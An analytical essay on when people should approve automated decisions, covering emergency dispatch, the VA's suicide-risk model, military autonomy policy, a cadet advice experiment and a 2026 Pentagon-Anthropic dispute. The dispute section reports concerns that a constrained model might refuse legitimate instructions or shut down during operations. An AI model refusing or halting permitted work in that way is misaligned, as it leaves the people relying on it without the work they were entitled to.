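Let *q* be the chance that a proposed action is wrong, *H* the harm of taking a wrong action and *M* the harm of failing to take a right one. A reviewer stops a share *c* of the wrong actions and, by mistake, a share *m* of the right ones. *D* is the average additional harm from delaying a right action. Checking first does less harm than acting at once when

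*q* × *c* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × (*m* × *M* + *D*).

Emergency calls show how much *D* can matter. In a randomised trial published in 2021, Blomberg and colleagues tested software that analysed emergency calls in Copenhagen for signs of cardiac arrest. About one alert in eight was for a confirmed arrest. Dispatchers recognised 93 percent of confirmed arrests with the alerts and 91 percent without them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

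Suppose an agency let similar software send ambulances by itself, and 125 of every 1,000 alerts were right. If waiting a minute for a dispatcher to confirm each alert raised those 125 patients' risk of death by 5 percentage points, about six more of them would die. If each of the 875 ambulances sent needlessly had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a death elsewhere by being unavailable, sending them all would cause about one death. The agency should therefore send the ambulance at once and let the dispatcher recall it.

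The same software accuracy can justify different rules in different military settings. Suppose 50 of 1,000 proposed attacks are wrong, and a reviewer stops 30 of those but also blocks 95 of the 950 right ones. For a strike planned days ahead, the delay may do no harm. Review is then worthwhile unless missing a right target is more than about a third as bad as attacking a wrong one. For a ship under missile attack, the time spent on review might let through 190 real missiles in addition to the 95 the reviewer wrongly blocks the ship from firing at. Automatic defence would then do less harm than review unless firing at a wrong target were more than 9.5 times as bad as letting a missile through.

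These figures are invented, and people disagree about how to weigh one death against another. A favourable calculation also cannot make an unlawful attack lawful. But the comparison shows what an agency must measure before it can say whether a person should approve each action.

### Four questions for a particular use

| Situation | Can anyone reverse the error? | Is there time to check? | Does the checker have independent evidence? | Which mistake is usually worse? |
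|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alert that a hospital patient is deteriorating | A needless examination does little harm, but a missed decline may be fatal | Usually minutes or hours | Yes, the clinician can examine the patient | Missing a real decline |
| AI summary for a social worker | Often, if someone notices before acting on it | Usually hours or days | Yes, if the social worker reads the original | Leaving out a danger |
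| Emergency dispatch | An ambulance can turn back, but nobody can recover lost minutes | Seconds | Partly, from the caller | Sending help too late |
| Proposed military target | No, once the weapon has struck | Seconds for an incoming missile, days for a planned strike | Only with a source the software did not use | Wrongful killing in a planned strike, failing to fire in missile defence |

A hospital alert should prompt a clinician to examine the patient, which can provide evidence the software lacked. Frequent false alarms are tolerable only while staff still respond to them. The greater danger is that staff take the absence of an alert as a sign that the patient is well.

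Staff have the most time for review in the case of the social worker's summary. The British social worker in *Fault Lines* noticed that a summary was wrong only because they read it. An agency can require staff to check the original before they change a care plan, since a few minutes' delay rarely matters. But it can enforce this rule only for tools it knows about. Participants in the same study described council staff secretly putting sensitive case notes into public chatbots, and one reported well over a thousand ChatGPT users a month on a council's network.

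### Predicting suicide among veterans

Many of the US government's most consequential uses of AI are medical. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) reported 215 of the 445 high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory, according to Government Executive. GAO found that the VA had trouble hiring and developing AI staff and securing sensitive data.

One of its older systems, REACH VET, has used a statistical model since 2017 to estimate patients' risk of suicide from their health records, including diagnoses, prescriptions and hospital stays. Each month the model flags the 0.1 percent of patients at each medical facility with the highest predicted risk, but it does not choose their treatment. A coordinator tells each patient's clinician, who reviews the patient's care and contacts the patient.

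When McCarthy and colleagues tested an early version in 2015, patients in the top 0.1 percent died by suicide at about 30 times the average rate. That is a strong prediction, but the flagged group still accounted for only about 3 percent of suicides (0.1 percent × 30). If the average rate is 40 deaths per 100,000 patients a year, about one flagged patient in 1,000 will die by suicide in a given month. Flagging the other 999 is defensible because the response is an offer of help, but it would not be if a flag led to forced treatment. About 97 percent of suicides occur among people without a flag, so a clinician should never treat the absence of one as reassurance. The department has since revised the model, so its current figures may differ.

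McCarthy and colleagues evaluated the programme itself in the journal *JAMA Network Open* in 2021. They found about 5 percent fewer documented suicide attempts but no measurable difference in suicide deaths. The programme did not assign patients at random, and closer contact with patients may change how many attempts clinicians hear about.

The result for deaths is even harder to interpret because deaths are so rare. Reliably detecting a 10 percent reduction would take about 1,400 deaths in each of two equally large groups. If the model flags 6,000 patients a month and six of them die, it would take almost 20 years to reach 1,400 deaths. The evaluation therefore does not show that the programme saves lives, but it is also only weak evidence that the programme does not.

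In January 2026, VA's inspector general warned in a preliminary memorandum that the department had no formal mechanism to identify, track or resolve risks to patients from the generative AI chat tools that clinicians could use with health information. The warning was about this missing process rather than a known number of injured patients, which the department would have trouble producing without one. Auditors can compare the score and date of a suicide-risk flag with later events, but if a chat tool leaves an allergy out of a summary, there may be no record of the error beyond the incomplete summary.

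### What "human judgment" requires of the military

OMB's memorandum leaves autonomous weapons to a Department of Defense directive, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, last updated in January 2023. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to apply what the department then called "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

This standard does not require a human in the loop. A commander can exercise judgment by deciding where, when and against what kind of target a weapon may operate, and the weapon may then select and attack targets by itself. The directive requires senior officials to review many such weapons before development and again before use. It exempts from this review some defensive systems that intercept sudden attacks on bases, ships or vehicles, if an operator supervises them and they target objects, not people. The exemption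 fits the cases in which delay is most dangerous. The directive does not define how much judgment is "appropriate", so an auditor would need to know what the commander knew about the weapon's error rate, what limits the commander set and whether anyone could stop an attack.

The 2023 text of the directive may no longer be in force. On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the department to rewrite it within 90 days (by September 3), partly to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego. In a letter a week later, Gallego (2026) asked how the department would protect service members and allies if the new version shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. In July, Tan (2026) noted in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons"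 means.

The department is also under pressure to move quickly. According to GAO, its January 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI first" fighting force and sets new timelines for development. Vincent (2026) reported on December 2 that an internal memo has since set near-term deadlines for establishing an Autonomous Warfare Command.

### Who checks the military's AI

In October 2026, GAO published an audit of Responsible AI, the department's approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. The department intends this work to speed up adoption, since troops will not readily use a system they distrust. But the office responsible for it had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, as Oliverio (2026) also reported. Officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the others during a reorganisation.

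The department's main working group on the subject did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), a news summary of the audit. Officials from four parts of the department said that during the gap they had faced problems that collaboration would have helped solve. The group had no charter setting how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could lapse again. In April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were unfinished.

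GAO also asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after launch, and four had not identified its operational risks. Ten uses cannot represent the 378 or more that the department has counted, and the survey took place in summer 2025, before the new strategy. The military services also do much of their own testing, so an empty post does not prove that a weapon is unsafe. Still, the department was trying to speed up AI adoption while the office meant to coordinate its safeguards lacked most of its staff. The department accepted GAO's recommendations to give the group a charter and address the staff shortage.

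### Cadets, the public and wrong advice

Military training might make people better at resisting a machine's mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) tested this with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. Each cadet saw pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, the cadet then received advice, which the researchers described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could change the answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

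The comparison group was 702 members of the public in nine countries who had done the same task in 2022. All were aged 25 or younger and had some university education. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. These shares include rounds in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues counted only rounds with wrong advice and adjusted for differences between the groups, the shares were about 8 percent for cadets and about 18 percent for the public.

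The cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77 percent of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds, compared with 52 percent for the public, which is hardly better than guessing. The gap in following wrong advice remained after adjustment for practice scores, so skill does not obviously explain it. But the experiment did not isolate the effect of military training, and the cadets had volunteered for a small course credit. They faced no danger, fatigue or pressure from a commander. The experiment could not measure omission errors, such as failing to notice a threat when the system raises no alert.

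Both groups failed to switch to the AI's right answer in about 45 percent of the easier rounds, which Kahn and colleagues describe as algorithm aversion. But the number of rounds they analyzed suggests that this figure may include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. If so, it is weak evidence of distrust.

Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, although it was wrong just as often in both cases. Relying more on a well-tested system is generally sensible, but a system's good record can also make a careful reviewer more likely to accept a particular mistake.

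### How long people look at a target

Israel has used AI systems called Gospel and Lavender to recommend targets in Gaza. Early reports said that officers had only seconds to check each person Lavender proposed, similar to the time the cadets had for each aircraft. Kahn and colleagues believe that this was probably incorrect, and that the system's use reflected the confidence levels that commanders accepted under Israel's rules of engagement. They rely on a later newspaper report, cited in a footnote, so the length of the checks remains contested.

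The confidence level would matter even with longer checks. If commanders accept targets with an average confidence of 90 percent, and the scores are accurate, about 100 of every 1,000 people proposed as targets will be wrongly identified before review. How many of those 100 survive depends on what evidence reviewers have that the software did not use.

American forces have also made targeting much faster. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 20 people using the Maven Smart System, which combines data and analyses images, performed about as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war with Iran, the system reportedly gave senior commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. If 20 people divided 1,000 proposed targets among themselves and each worked for ten hours, each target would get 12 minutes of one person's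 time. That may be enough to confirm a missile launcher from a recent image, but not to establish who is inside a house.

More human involvement does not always save lives. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected that result under extreme stress.

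### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department and the AI company Anthropic disagreed about who may decide that a model is too unreliable for a lethal use. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using its model Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told officials to require AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use".

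Anthropic refused. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), accepted in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that such weapons might eventually be vital to national defence. But he argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without people, and would endanger troops and civilians. He said that the company had offered to help improve their reliability, and that neither restriction had held back the military's use of Claude so far.

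The department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, according to Fortune (2026). The department objected to a supplier having the final say. Parnell said in a statement quoted by the news site Common Dreams that no company would "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions", and that the restrictions could put troops at risk.

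In March, Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the department ordered the company's products removed within 180 days. Officials feared that Anthropic could change Claude's safeguards or that Claude might stop working during an operation. They cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026). Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding and said it had no remote "kill switch".

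The courts have disagreed. In August, a federal judge in California struck down a parallel designation under a different law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views. On September 25, an appeals court in Washington upheld the main designation by two votes to one. The majority cited the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" in the middle of military operations, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). The dissenting judge argued that the law did not cover a contractor's honest and open enforcement of limits on its product. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13, as Morse (2026) describes in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*

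Each side described a way in which unreliable AI could kill people. A model could attack the wrong target or refuse a legitimate instruction during a rescue. The appeals court decided whether the law allowed the exclusion, not whether Claude could safely control a weapon, and Amodei gave no error rate for that use in his statement.

The department is right that elected governments, not suppliers, should normally decide how to use force. But allowing "any lawful use" protects people only as far as the law does, and the directive on autonomous weapons is a policy that the department can rewrite. A supplier may also know more than its customer about how its model fails. The department could keep the final decision and still require suppliers to disclose those failures and independent testers to check the disclosures.

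### Must a person always approve?

The first reason to always require human approval is that a death cannot be undone, while a short delay before a planned strike usually does little harm by comparison. A person may also recognise something that no sensor recorded, and a named official who approved the attack can be held responsible. Software can also repeat one mistake very quickly. If a faulty system makes ten wrong attacks a minute and an operator takes three minutes to notice, it will have made 30. Requiring approval for each attack would give the operator a chance to stop the first.

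However, a person cannot approve every interception when missiles arrive seconds apart, and a patient in cardiac arrest cannot wait for a committee. People also make fatal mistakes, as on the *Vincennes*. An approval rule may achieve little if the official sees only the machine's conclusion and has no time to question it. In such cases, people can have more control by setting limits in advance. They can allow an automatic defence to fire only at incoming missiles, in a certain area and for a few hours, and require it to stop after three shots unless an operator renews its authority. In the example above, the three-shot limit would cut wrong attacks from 30 to three.

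An agency can choose between these approaches by comparing how well people, the system and the two together perform, as it would for benefit claims, but under realistic time pressure. It also has to measure how much harm the delay does. Missile defence tests should include friendly and civilian aircraft, because a system that performs well over an empty sea may fail near an airport. Testers should also plant wrong recommendations and rehearse communications failures.

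On the present evidence, a person with independent information should approve any planned attack on people, because there is usually time to check and a mistaken killing cannot be undone. An ambulance can be sent automatically, because a dispatcher can call it back. Automatic missile defence can be justified within tested limits. If there is no time for a check and nobody has shown that the system is reliable, the agency should not use it to kill, because a lack of time does not make the system more accurate.
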